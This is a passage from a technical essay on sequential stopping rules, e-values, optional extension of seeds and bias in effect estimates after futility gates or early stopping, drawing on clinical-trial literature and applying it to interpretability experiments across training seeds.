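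The test performed badly with very small stages. With one seed per stage and up to three stages, it never detected the difference. With two stages of three seeds, its power was 21 per cent, and it used an average of 5.98 of the possible six seeds, so it almost never stopped at the first look. The lower limit on p-values explains this. Three seeds per algorithm allow only ten values of the absolute difference, so even the most extreme has a probability of 0.1, but the threshold at the first of two stages is only 0.025. Mathieu and colleagues advise making N × K at least 30, although many comparisons will stop well before that.

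The main AdaStop experiment compared four algorithms on five simulated robots, with five seeds per stage and up to six stages. With five seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.0079, just below the first-stage threshold of 0.0083. On one robot, AdaStop settled every comparison involving SAC after five seeds. Comparisons that ended without a difference used all 30 seeds, because the basic version has no futility stop. An optional rule for accepting equality early settled all the comparisons on another robot after ten seeds.

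The guarantee is weaker when two algorithms have the same average but different distributions. Mathieu and colleagues simulated such cases with five stages of five seeds. When one algorithm's scores split evenly into two clusters, the false positive rate was as high as 9.5 per cent instead of 5. When a tenth of its scores lay far above the others, the rate reached 20 per cent. A circuit that forms in only one model in ten would produce scores like that, so a team that suspects clusters has another reason to count successes.

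*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of robot controllers by whether each completed a task. Its method, STEP, fixes a maximum number of trials and divides the permitted chance of a false positive equally among them. It calculates how likely two equally good controllers would be to produce each possible pair of success counts, then marks as many pairs as it can as stopping points without exceeding the permitted chance. In simulations, STEP stayed within the 5 per cent limit, while repeating an ordinary fixed-sample test after each trial exceeded it.

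In one experiment, Snyder and colleagues tested a single controller on familiar and unfamiliar objects. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials in one setting and 28 per cent in the other, and STEP and two rival methods needed 7 to 14 trials per setting to detect the difference. When the success rates were 59 and 68 per cent, none of the methods reached a decision in 100 trials. Sequential testing saves the most trials when the difference is large, and it can't make up for too few trials when the difference is small.

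The university slides *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning* describe AdaStop in simplified form, as adding one seed at a time until the difference is confirmed. In Mathieu and colleagues' tests, using one seed per stage gave only 56 per cent power even with six stages, so students who follow the slides literally should allow for many more stages.

### Looking after every seed

Unlike the methods above, Wald's likelihood-ratio test needs no maximum or schedule. It suits experiments in which each seed either shows the mechanism or does not. As before, suppose an uninteresting mechanism appears in 30 per cent of seeds and a common one in 80 per cent. The team starts with evidence of 1 and, after each seed, multiplies it by how many times as likely the result is if the mechanism is common. That ratio is 0.8/0.3 = 8/3 for a seed that shows the mechanism and 0.2/0.7 = 2/7 for one that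 does not. The team declares the mechanism common when the evidence reaches 20.

Three successes in three seeds give (8/3)³ = 18.96, just below the threshold. A fourth gives 50.6 and ends the study. Each of the first three failures raises the number of successes needed by one, so the possible stopping points within ten seeds are four successes out of four seeds, five out of six, six out of eight and seven out of ten.

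The limit of 20 keeps the chance of a false declaration to at most 5 per cent, however often the team looks. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* by treating the evidence as a gambler's wealth. If the mechanism appears in 30 per cent of seeds, each seed multiplies the wealth on average by 0.3 × 8/3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 1, so the game is fair. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20, since quitting at that point would otherwise be worth more than £1 on average. This is Ville's inequality, and in general the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the mechanism appears in fewer than 30 per cent of seeds, the gambler loses money on average and the 5 per cent bound still holds.

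An e-value is any measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, calls the theory of e-values the period's most technically novel development. Machine learning researchers have begun to apply it. For example, *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2025) uses e-values to stop testing model settings early.

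Later experiments can also add to the team's evidence, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) emphasises. If the team runs out of money after three successes, it can publish 18.96, and another team can train a fourth model months later and multiply that number by the multiplier for its own result. The second team may use different multipliers, provided it chooses them before seeing its data and they average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An ordinary p-value from three seeds can't be extended this way.

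### How many seeds it takes

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) approximates the time to reach a limit as the logarithm of the limit divided by the average logarithm of the evidence per observation. For a common mechanism and a limit of 20, each seed contributes 0.8 × ln(8/3) + 0.2 × ln(2/7) = 0.53 on average, and ln 20 is 3.0, so the formula gives 5.6 seeds. The exact average is higher, about 6.9 seeds, because the evidence usually overshoots 20.

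The table compares this rule with the earlier designs and with Wald's original test, which stops when the likelihood ratio rises to 16 or falls to 0.21.

| Rule | Uninteresting: declared | Common: declared | Average seeds (uninteresting / common) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seeds, six successes, no gate | 4.7% | 96.7% | 10 / 10 |
| Two of three to continue, then six of ten | 3.3% | 88.1% | 4.5 / 9.3 |
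| Evidence of 20, at most 10 seeds | 2.4% | 89.9% | 9.9 / 6.2 |
| Evidence of 20, at most 17 seeds | 2.6% | 97.6% | 16.7 / 6.7 |
| Evidence of 16 or 0.21, no maximum | 4.0% | 91% | 3.8 / 5.0 |

With a maximum of ten seeds, checking the result after each seed saves the team from training nearly four models when a mechanism is common, but it misses more common mechanisms than the fixed test does. To match the fixed test's power, the team must allow up to 17 models. It would rarely need that many for a common mechanism but would usually train all 17 for an uninteresting one.

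Wald's test with two limits has more power than the three-seed gate and does better on both averages, with only slightly more false declarations. The study ends with a declaration after three successes in a row, or without one after two failures in a row. About 4 per cent of studies of a common mechanism go past ten seeds. This is the best design in the table for a team that trains its models one after another and can occasionally train a few extra. Its advantage shrinks if the team trains models in parallel, because several may still be running when the evidence crosses a limit.

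Wald's test, however, requires the team to stop at the lower limit. If the team sometimes continues past it, Ville's inequality guarantees only that the rate of false declarations stays below 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. A team that may override a futility stop should therefore require evidence of 20, even though three successes will no longer be enough.

Either version also depends on the 80 per cent that the team chose at the start. If the mechanism appears in 60 per cent of seeds, each seed adds an average of 0.09 to the logarithm of the evidence, and the formula gives 34 seeds. If it appears in fewer than 56 per cent, the evidence tends to shrink and will usually never reach the limit. A team could bet on 60 per cent instead, which makes the multipliers 2 and 4/7. The formula then gives 16 seeds for a mechanism that appears in 60 per cent of seeds. For one that appears in 80 per cent, it gives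 6.8, compared with 5.6 under the original bet. The more modest bet is sensible unless the team has good reason to expect the mechanism in nearly every model.

Automated research systems also use Wald's test. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), an AI agent searches for better network designs and uses the test to abandon weak training runs. About 55 per cent of the runs were weak, and the agent abandoned them after an average of 38 per cent of their planned length. The paper reports that this allowed 35 per cent more experiments per hour, although its formula gives 52 per cent for those inputs.

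### Intervals that allow for every look

A team that measures the size of an effect can use a confidence sequence. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95 per cent probability that all of them contain the true value. At each sample size, the team calculates the evidence against every possible value of the effect and keeps the values for which the evidence is still below 20. It can stop at any point, for instance when the interval no longer includes zero. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) constructed such intervals without assuming that the data are normally distributed.

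These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In the running example, an ordinary 95 per cent interval after ten seeds extends 2.2 points on either side of the average. A standard confidence sequence for bell-shaped data, tuned to be narrow at around ten seeds, extends 3.5 points and would need about 25 seeds to narrow to 2.2. The difference was larger in *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of software that limits what AI agents spend. For two error rates, the ordinary upper bounds were 6.6 and 7.4 per cent, while the bounds that allowed for continuous looking were 19.2 and 21.4 per cent.

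Such protection is excessive for a team that knows it will never train more than ten models. Snyder and colleagues found that a test valid for any number of trials had much less power than STEP when the success rates were close, because it guarded against errors at looks that would never happen. With a firm budget, alpha spending or a test with a fixed maximum is usually better. E-values are more useful when the number of seeds isn't known in advance, or when other teams may add data later.

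### Adding seeds after a near miss

Most researchers who add data have no formal rule. For example, they get a p-value of 0.08, run a few more seeds and test again. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* calls this optional extension. Researchers also usually apply it unevenly. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* observes that reviewers often request more participants when p is 0.07 but almost never when it is 0.03, although more data could just as easily overturn the 0.03 result.

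*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* works through a case in which the null hypothesis is true and the first sample gives p = 0.08. The researcher then adds as many as four batches, each a quarter of the original sample size, and tests after each one. The paper puts the chance of reaching 0.05 at two thirds, which is close to the sum of the chances for the four tests. But those chances overlap, so the correct figure is about one third, which is still a high chance of a false positive.

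The overall false positive rate rises less, because near misses are uncommon. Suppose the team runs ten seeds, adds five more only if p is between 0.05 and 0.10, and then tests once more. If there is no effect, 5 per cent of studies fall in that range, and about a fifth of those become significant, so the false positive rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent. Power to detect the planned effect rises from 90 to 94 per cent. A significant result is therefore still about 16 times as likely when the effect is real as when it is absent, compared with 18 times without the extension.

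So the habit is fairly harmless if the team adds a fixed number of seeds, once, and only when the result narrowly misses significance. Those conditions are easy to break with seeds. Training another model may take only a few hours, so the team can add one at a time and test after each, as in Szucs's simulation. It may also start from three seeds instead of ten, or decide that a p-value of 0.2 is close enough to justify adding more. *Too True to be Bad* shows that with 70 per cent power and a 5 per cent false positive rate, a significant result favours a real effect by 14 to 1. If repeated testing and similar practices push the false positive rate to 50 per cent, power rises to 97 per cent, but a significant result favours a real effect by only about 2 to 1.

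A team that expects to be tempted to add seeds can plan the extension in advance. In the example with ten seeds and then five, lowering the significance threshold to 0.04 for both tests brings the false positive rate back to 5 per cent. *ERRAND* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, registered eight seeds for one important comparison and authorised in advance an extension to eleven to improve precision. An extension has little effect on the false positive rate if it depends on how much the results vary and not on whether they favour the hypothesis.

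Brannath and Fischer describe a way to make an unplanned extension valid, as long as the team decides on it before the study is over. Suppose the plan requires six successes in ten seeds, and two of the first three models succeed. An uninteresting mechanism would then have a 12.6 per cent chance of producing the four more successes needed. The team may replace the rest of the study with any new design whose false positive rate is no higher than that. For instance, it could train twelve more models instead of seven and require six successes among those twelve, which an uninteresting mechanism would achieve 11.8 per cent of the time. The chance of confirming a common mechanism would rise from 96.7 to 99.6 per cent. If the team has already finished all ten seeds with five successes, the original test can no longer be passed, so this method allows no extension.

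The alternative is to use a pilot only to choose the number of seeds, then test once. For claims that two methods perform equally well, Knopov and Shvai provide a formula for calculating the required number of runs from the variance between runs. They checked it against collections of up to a thousand independently trained models, and with five or more runs per method, its predicted power was within 5 percentage points of the actual power. Using the pilot's variance estimate directly in the formula often gave too few runs, because small pilots tend to underestimate the variance. Using the upper end of a confidence interval for the variance greatly reduced this problem but requires more runs.

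## Estimating an effect that has passed a gate

When a study passes a gate and reaches ten seeds, the team usually reports the average effect across all ten. That average tends to be too high, even if the team followed its stopping rule, because the first three models had to show a large enough effect for the study to continue. This is a form of winner's curse, in which estimates selected for being large tend to be too large. The error has an exact formula when there is a single gate. Several methods can remove it, but most make the estimate less precise.

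### How much one gate adds

Suppose the true average effect is δ, results vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, and the team continues to N seeds only if the first n₁ average more than c. Without a gate, the average of the first n₁ seeds would follow a bell curve centred on δ, with a standard error of σ/√n₁. The gate cuts off everything below c, and the rest of the curve has the average

δ + (σ/√n₁) × φ(a)/Φ(a), where a = (δ − c)√n₁/σ.

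Here a is the distance from the gate up to the true effect, in standard errors. Φ(a) is the chance of passing, and φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a. The gate has no influence on the later seeds, so they still average δ. Since the first n₁ seeds make up a share n₁/N of the total, the average of all N is too high by

(σ√n₁/N) × φ(a)/Φ(a).

We can measure effects in units of σ, which is 3.6 points in the running example. Suppose the true effect and the gate are both 0.5, and the gate comes after the first three of ten seeds. Then a is 0, half of all studies pass, and φ(a)/Φ(a) is 0.399/0.5 = 0.80. Among the studies that pass, the first three seeds average 0.5 + 0.80/√3 = 0.96 and the other seven average 0.5. The average over all ten seeds is 0.64, which is more than a quarter above the true effect.

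The overestimate is largest when a study needs luck to pass the gate. If the true effect is zero, only 19 per cent of studies pass this gate, and their ten seeds average 0.25. If the true effect is 1.5, then 96 per cent pass and the average is 1.52. A lenient gate adds little bias to estimates of real effects. For example, when the planned effect of 3.7 points is real, studies that pass the futility boundary recommended earlier report 3.8 on average.

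The same thing happens when the team counts successes. If the gate requires at least two successes in the first three of ten seeds, a mechanism that appears in 30 per cent of seeds averages 2.125 successes in those three when it passes, and 2.1 in the other seven, so the team finds it in 42 per cent of seeds on average. A mechanism that appears in 80 per cent of seeds nearly always passes, and when it does, the team finds it in 82 per cent on average.

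### The studies that stopped

Studies that fail the gate tend to underestimate the effect. In the example with a true effect of 0.5, the three seeds in these studies average 0.04. If a mechanism appears in 80 per cent of seeds, teams that fail the gate and stop after three seeds will have seen it in 31 per cent of them on average.

Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, distinguish two kinds of bias. An estimate can have a lot of one and none of the other. Conditional bias is the average error among studies that took a given path, such as passing the gate, while unconditional bias is the average error over all the studies that started.

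In this example, half of the studies report 0.64 on average and half report 0.04, so the unconditional average is 0.34. This is too low because it gives a study with three seeds as much weight as one with ten. Weighting each study by its number of seeds gives exactly 0.5. Ten thousand such studies would train 65,000 models. Whether a model gets trained depends only on the results of earlier models, not on its own, so the average effect across the 65,000 models is 0.5. Wald proved this as a general identity for sequential sampling. A reader who can see every study, including those that stopped, can therefore get the right answer from the weighted average without any correction.

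### Reporting only what is significant

Many teams add another filter by writing up only significant results. With ten seeds and a known standard deviation, an average has to exceed 0.62 to be significant. A true effect of 0.5 is below that, so any study that reports it as significant must overstate it.

Without a gate, 35 per cent of studies of this effect would be significant in the expected direction, and their estimates would average 0.83. With the gate, 26 per cent would be significant in that direction, and their estimates would average 0.85. The gate raises the average only slightly because most studies that reach significance without a gate would have passed it anyway.

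In a 2014 paper on type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin proposed the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is about 1.7 in the example, with or without the gate. It falls quickly as power rises, to about 1.06 at 90 per cent power, because nearly every study is then significant. The count of successes behaves the same way. When the team declares a mechanism that appears in 30 per cent of seeds, it has found the mechanism in 63 per cent on average, an exaggeration ratio of 2.1. For a mechanism in 80 per cent of seeds, the average is 82 per cent.

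In a real field, the exaggeration depends on how large true effects usually are. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million drug trials using estimates from four physicians and four pharmacists of how often new drugs work and how well. The panel expected half of new drugs to have no effect. Each trial had one early look, with an O'Brien–Fleming threshold for stopping. In the 4.7 per cent of trials that stopped early, the median apparent reduction in risk was 55 per cent, while the median true reduction was 39 per cent.

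Liu and Garrison then ran trials of the same kind to completion without an early look and kept the significant ones. These still overstated the reduction by a median of 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for the trials that stopped early. Large trials that stopped early overstated it by only 2 points. The number of outcome events explained most of the difference, and a stricter stopping threshold hardly helped. When Liu and Garrison assumed that fewer drugs worked, the overstatement in stopped trials rose from 15 to 24 points. Fewer than 1 per cent of the significant trials involved a harmful drug, so errors of sign were rare. Testing unlikely hypotheses on a few seeds is much like running the small trials, so an interpretability team that does this should doubt the size of its effect more than the direction.

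### Ways to correct the estimate

The team could estimate the effect from the seven fresh seeds alone. Their average is unbiased because they were not selected based on their results, but its standard error is 0.38 instead of the 0.32 that ten seeds would normally give.

It is possible to do better without discarding any data. Given that all ten seeds average m and that the study passed the gate, the team can calculate what the last seven would have averaged in a typical study with the same m. This calculation, an application of the Rao–Blackwell theorem, gives the estimate

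m − [n₁/(N − n₁)] × s × φ(w)/Φ(w),

where s = σ√(1/n₁ − 1/N) and w = (m − c)/s. If the ten seeds average 0.64, the corrected estimate is 0.51. Among studies that pass the gate, it averages exactly the true effect, with a standard error of 0.35 in this example.

Another approach is to subtract the bias. The bias depends on the unknown true effect, so the team finds the value of δ for which the single-gate formula gives the observed average. For an average of 0.64, that value is 0.50. Kimani, Todd and Stallard (2013), in *Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials with early stopping*, found that a correction of this kind subtracted slightly too much in their simulations, and it does here too.

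The table compares these methods on studies that pass the gate when the true effect is 0.5. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so it includes both bias and random variation.

| Estimate | Average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of ten seeds | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Average of the last seven seeds | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Unbiased estimate from all ten | 0.50 | 0.35 |
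| Bias-corrected average | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Shrunken average | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The ordinary average has a smaller typical error than any of the three unbiased or bias-corrected estimates, because removing the bias adds more error through random variation than it takes away. Kimani and colleagues studied trials that could stop only for futility and found that the ordinary estimate had the smallest squared error and the fresh data alone had the largest. Those trials also picked the best of several treatments, which adds its own bias. They still recommend the unbiased estimate, since regulators care particularly about not overstating a treatment's effect. It is also a reasonable choice for a paper about a circuit, because combining several studies averages out their random errors but not a bias they all share. The ordinary average also loses nearly all of its advantage when there is no effect,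 where its typical error is 0.37.

The ordinary confidence interval is also too high more often than it is too low. In this example, the 95 per cent interval still contains the true effect in 95 per cent of studies that pass, but it lies entirely above the effect in 4.7 per cent and entirely below it in only 0.3 per cent.

A team has to choose a correction that suits its question. Grayling and Wason (2022), in *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial*, compared nine estimators in five example trials and found that none was best in all five. One estimator is unbiased over all the studies that start, including those that stop. With a futility gate, it compensates for the low estimates in the stopped studies by raising the estimates in those that continue. Grayling and Wason's formula for it would raise the 0.64 in the running example to 0.94. For studies that continue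 past such a gate, they favour the conditionally unbiased estimate, which is 0.51 in the example.

They also warn against conditional bias correction for studies that stopped. If a study stops with an average of 0.49, just below the gate of 0.5, the corrected estimate is the true effect that would typically produce 0.49 among studies that fail. Studies of strong effects rarely fail, but those that do nearly always fall just short, so the corrected estimate is about 34 standard deviations, which is absurd. A team that stops at the gate should report the ordinary average of its three seeds with a confidence interval, and say where the gate was.

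These formulas assume that results follow a bell curve. For present-or-absent results, Grayling and Wason recommend exact calculations, which are easy in the running example. Suppose that six of ten seeds show the mechanism and the study passed a gate requiring at least two successes in the first three. There are 105 ways to arrange the six successes with two among the first three seeds, and 35 ways with three. The first three therefore had 2.25 successes on average, which leaves 3.75 for the other seven, so the unbiased estimate is 54 per cent instead of 60. For seven, eight and nine successes in ten, it is 66, 79 and 90 per cent.

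### Pulling estimates towards what is usual

Shrinkage moves every estimate towards the typical value of similar effects, and moves noisy estimates further. Erik van Zwet and colleagues used a large collection of earlier clinical trials to work out how much to shrink the result of a new one.

Suppose the true effects of the circuits that teams propose average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ten-seed average has a variance of 0.1, so the team shrinks it toward zero by multiplying it by 0.25/(0.25 + 0.1) = 0.71. Among circuits that pass the gate, the true effects average 0.41. The ordinary estimates average 0.58 and the shrunken ones 0.41, so shrinkage corrects for the gate in this example without using the gate's position.

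Shrinkage works on average over many circuits but can be wrong for any one of them. For an exceptional circuit with a true effect of 1.5, it would give an estimate of about 1.1, and its typical error would be larger than that of the ordinary average. The table may overstate how well shrinkage works in practice, because a true effect of 0.5 is well within the assumed range. Nobody has assembled a collection of circuit effects comparable to the trial databases, so a team has to guess the range. Shrinkage is probably most useful as a check. If assuming a plausible range of true effects would halve the estimate, readers should not rely on the estimate's size.

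### Nine estimates from one trial

The choice of estimator can matter a great deal in a single study. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues, 2023) applies nine estimators to MUSEC, a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. The trial had one early look, at which it could stop for success but not for futility. At that look, 27 of 101 patients on the extract and 12 of 97 on placebo had found relief. The z-score was 2.54, just short of the 2.80 needed to stop, so the trial continued. At the end, 42 of 143 patients on the extract and 21 of 134 on placebo had found relief, a difference in proportions of 0.137.

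For the illustration, Robertson and colleagues ignored a change the investigators had made to the sample size at the early look. They calculated the standard errors assuming a true difference of 0.14.

| Estimate | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all patients | 0.137 | 0.054 |
| Patients before the look only | 0.144 | 0.057 |
| Unconditional, median-unbiased | 0.134 | 0.054 |
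| Unconditional, bias-corrected | 0.133 | 0.055 |
| Unconditional, unbiased | 0.128 | 0.054 |
| Patients after the look only | 0.114 | 0.111 |
| Conditional, unbiased | 0.172 | 0.071 |
| Conditional, median-unbiased | 0.185 | 0.080 |
| Conditional, bias-corrected | 0.191 | 0.073 |

A median-unbiased estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The unconditional methods lower the ordinary estimate slightly, because stopping for success makes estimates too high on average over all trials. The conditional methods that use all the patients raise the ordinary estimate by 26 to 39 per cent.

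They raise it because a trial that could have stopped for success, but did not, tends to give too low an estimate. Its early results cannot have been extremely good, or it would have ended. The bias of the ordinary estimate in such a trial is

−(σ√n₁/N) × φ(a)/Φ(a),

where a is now the distance from the true effect up to the stopping boundary, in standard errors. This is the formula for passing a futility gate with its sign reversed. In simulations of the MUSEC design with a true difference of 0.14, Robertson and colleagues found that 37 per cent of trials stopped early. The ordinary estimate averaged 0.197 in those trials, 0.113 in the trials that continued, and 0.144 overall.

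The estimates 0.114 and 0.191 are both legitimate, but neither is a very good guide to the effect. The first comes from only 79 patients. The conditional corrections were unusually large because the early z-score was so close to the boundary, and they were also noisy. In the simulated trials that continued, the ordinary estimate was biased by −0.027, but its typical error was 0.047, compared with 0.071 for the conditionally unbiased estimate. Robertson and colleagues slightly prefer conditional estimates but acknowledge that statisticians disagree. More importantly, they want researchers to name the main estimate before seeing the data, so that a team can't pick whichever of the nine it likes best.

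The running example shows the same pattern if the team may stop for success after three seeds. Under the Pocock-type rule described earlier, with a true effect of 3.7 points, 30 per cent of studies stop at the early look and report an average of 6.1 points. The rest continue and report an average of 3.4. Weighting each study's estimate by its number of seeds again gives exactly 3.7.

Underestimates in continued trials can have practical consequences. Robertson and colleagues cite a reanalysis of GUSTO, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs given after heart attacks, which did not stop early. The reanalysis suggests that the trial understated the new treatment's benefit and so made the treatment look less cost-effective than it was.

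### The dispute over truncated trials

Medical researchers have argued since at least 2005 about whether trials that stop early for benefit, known as truncated trials, distort what doctors believe. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) collected 143 of them. The median trial stopped after 66 patients had experienced the outcome that ended it, and found that treatment reduced the risk by 47 per cent, a very large benefit for a medical treatment. Trials with fewer events reported larger effects.

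Truncated trials alone cannot show how large the true effects were, so Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, matched 91 of them with 424 non-truncated trials that addressed the same 63 questions. Reviewers who did not know the results judged which trials were similar enough to match. On average, the relative risk in the truncated trials was 0.71 times that in the others, so if the others found a 20 per cent reduction in risk, a truncated trial would typically find 43 per cent. For 39 of the 63 questions, the non-truncated trials together showed no significant benefit. The gap was largest for truncated trials with fewer than 500 events. Once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, using a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the gap.

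Several statisticians objected in letters to the journal. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor compared the analysis to a drug trial that assigns patients to the treatment group after seeing that they have recovered. Trials enter the truncated group because their results are good, so they are bound to look better than the rest. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a whole procedure, not of a subset of its results. Goodman had pointed out in a 2007 commentary, *Stopping at nothing*, that the average estimate from all trials with stopping boundaries differs very little from the true value. Robertson and colleagues list a 2016 paper by Wang, Rosner and Goodman among those that found no material bias.

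The two sides were mostly computing different averages. In the running example with an early look for success, the studies that stop report 6.1 points on average and those that continue report 3.4, a ratio of 1.8, although the true effect is 3.7 in both. Bassler and colleagues compared stopped trials with continued ones in their main analysis, which overstates the problem because the continued studies' estimates are too low. But a reader who sees only a study that stopped still gets an estimate about 1.65 times the true effect. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori answered the letters by pointing to their secondary analysis, which compared truncated trials with all trials, including the truncated ones. That analysis gave a ratio of relative risks of 0.85, a smaller gap in the same direction. They also argued that simulations are more orderly than real trials, since researchers may apply stopping rules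 loosely and journals may publish successes sooner.

Leaving out truncated trials to avoid their overestimates is a bad way to combine results, according to calculations by Schou and Marschner, who note its possible appeal in *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping*. In *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, Schou and Marschner (2011) examined trials that had a rule for stopping early but reached their planned end. Combining only these trials made the estimate too low and gave too much weight to the most biased of them, because their sample sizes overstated how much information they held. Including every trial gave an unbiased result. Walter and colleagues put the underestimate in a continued trial at about 10 to 20 per cent of the true effect when the trial has adequate power and one look at the halfway point. Schou, Marschner and Askie, in *Treatment effect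 estimates for nontruncated trials need adjustment when conducting sensitivity analyses*, point out that widely used guidelines recommend checking a review by omitting its truncated trials, without correcting the others.

The critics of early stopping later accepted much of this. In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013) agree that combining all trials with proper stopping rules leads to only trivial overestimates. They add that this doesn't hold if a truncated trial comes early and few others follow, if journals delay or reject less striking results, or if an apparent success discourages the trials that would correct it. The last concern may be exaggerated, since Murad, Guyatt and colleagues (2017) found in *Randomized trials addressing a similar question are commonly published after a trial* that further trials on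 much the same question often follow.

Both sides can therefore be right about different readers. Someone who combines every study, weighted by size, gets nearly the right answer, but someone who relies on a single small study that stopped for success does not. Interpretability researchers more often rely on a single study, because few circuits have several independent ones. Their gates also usually stop studies for futility, which reverses the direction of the errors. Estimates from stopped studies are then too low and those from completed studies too high, and the stopped studies tend to stay unpublished. In the example, completed studies alone would give an average of 0.64, and averaging more of them would not bring it down to the true value of 0.5.

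### How seldom anyone corrects

Statisticians have published bias corrections for decades, and regulators recommend them, but few trials use them. Robertson and colleagues cite a review of 68 group-sequential trials in leading medical journals. Of the 46 that had stopped early, only three reported a bias correction. A later review of 19 cancer trials that stopped early found none that reported one. Of the 143 trials that Montori and colleagues collected, 129 did not report an analysis that adjusted for the early stop.

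Robertson and colleagues suggest that many researchers don't correct for the bias because they believe it is negligible, often without having checked, while others don't know that corrections exist or can't find software for them. The bias is sometimes negligible, as when the effect is strong and the gate is lenient. A team can check by calculating the bias for several plausible true effects, along with the chance of passing the gate under each. Robertson and colleagues consider reporting these figures more transparent than giving a single corrected number, because the gap between a corrected and an ordinary estimate doesn't measure the error in that particular study. For the gate of 0.5 after three of ten seeds, the ordinary average is too high by 0.25 if the true effect is zero, by 0.14 if it is 0.5 and by 0.02 if it is 1.5.

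### Sizing the main study from a pilot

An inflated estimate does more damage when a team uses it to plan the next experiment. Suppose the team treats the first three seeds as a pilot and sizes a separate main study to have 90 per cent power for the effect the pilot found. With a known standard deviation, the main study needs (1.96 + 1.28)²/δ² seeds, or 10.5/δ².

If the true effect is 0.5, the main study needs about 42 seeds. But the average estimate from pilots that pass the gate is 0.96, and a team relying on that figure would plan for only 12 seeds, which gives 41 per cent power to detect the true effect. The main study would then probably miss the effect, and the team might conclude that the circuit had not replicated when the real problem was too few seeds. If the result were significant, the estimate would again be inflated, because with so little power only results that overestimate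 the effect by chance can reach significance.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that researchers who use a small trial to plan a larger one may care more about the precision of its estimate than about its bias. That preference is harder to defend after a strict gate on three seeds. Among pilots that pass, the estimates have an average error of 0.46 and a standard deviation of only 0.35, so they look fairly consistent across pilots even though they are biased by more than they typically vary.

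Shrinking the pilot's estimate helps. With the same assumed range of true effects as before, the team would multiply 0.96 by 0.43, which gives 0.41 and a main study of about 62 seeds. That is more seeds than this circuit needs, but 0.41 is the average true effect of the circuits that pass. A team without a defensible range can ignore the pilot's average and plan for the smallest effect that would matter, as Li and colleagues advise, using the pilot only to find bugs and roughly estimate the variance. If that smallest effect is 0.5 and the budget covers ten models, the team can calculate before any training that the study will probably miss it.

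## Running many candidate mechanisms through the same gate

Research groups often put many suspected mechanisms through the same gate. The share of their claims that turn out wrong then depends on how many of those candidates were correct and on each study's error rates.

### A hundred candidates

Suppose a group has 100 candidates. Twenty are common mechanisms that appear in 80 per cent of seeds, and the other 80 are uninteresting ones that appear in 30 per cent. The group doesn't know which are which. It tests each candidate with the earlier design, which requires two successes in three seeds to continue and six in ten for a declaration. All the figures for this programme are calculated averages.

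The gate passes about 18 common mechanisms and 17 uninteresting ones. It stops nearly four fifths of the uninteresting mechanisms, but there were four times as many of them as common ones at the start. If the group reported every mechanism that passed, about half of its reports would be wrong.

If the group trains the other seven models for each survivor, it declares 17.6 common mechanisms and 2.7 uninteresting ones, so about 13 per cent of its declarations are wrong. It trains 546 models in total, compared with 1,000 if every candidate got ten seeds.

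| Plan | Common mechanisms declared | Uninteresting ones declared | Share wrong | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report whatever passes the gate | 17.9 | 17.3 | 49% | 300 |
| Gate, then six of ten | 17.6 | 2.7 | 13% | 546 |
| Gate, then seven of ten | 16.4 | 0.7 | 4% | 546 |
| No gate, six of ten | 19.3 | 3.8 | 16% | 1,000 |
| No gate, six of ten, until 546 runs are used up | 10.6 | 2.1 | 16% | 546 |
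| No gate, four of five | 14.7 | 2.5 | 14% | 500 |
| Wald's test with limits of 16 and 0.21 | 18.2 | 3.2 | 15% | 404 |

With 546 runs and no gate, the group could give ten seeds to only about 55 candidates and would find 10.6 common mechanisms. This comparison overstates the gate's advantage, since a group without one could also run fewer seeds per candidate. With five seeds each and a threshold of four, it would find 14.7 with 500 runs. The gate still does better because it uses the later seeds only on reasonably promising candidates. Wald's test needs even fewer runs if the group can train its models one at a time.

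So the gate is worth using, provided that the group runs the later seeds and bases its decision on them. But the share of wrong declarations rises quickly as good candidates become rarer. If only five of the 100 candidates were common, 82 per cent of the mechanisms that passed the gate would be uninteresting, as would 42 per cent of those the group declared after ten seeds. Requiring seven successes in ten seeds would reduce the 42 per cent to 17 per cent, and the group would lose only about 7 per cent of the common mechanisms it would otherwise find.

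The saving also assumes that each candidate needs its own trained models, for instance because each concerns a different task. If all 100 candidates are circuits in the same kind of model, the group can train ten models and look for every circuit in each, so the gate saves only measurement time. The candidates' results are then also correlated, because three unusual models could let many uninteresting circuits through the gate together. The average number that pass is still 17, but the actual number varies more between programmes.

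### The best of many

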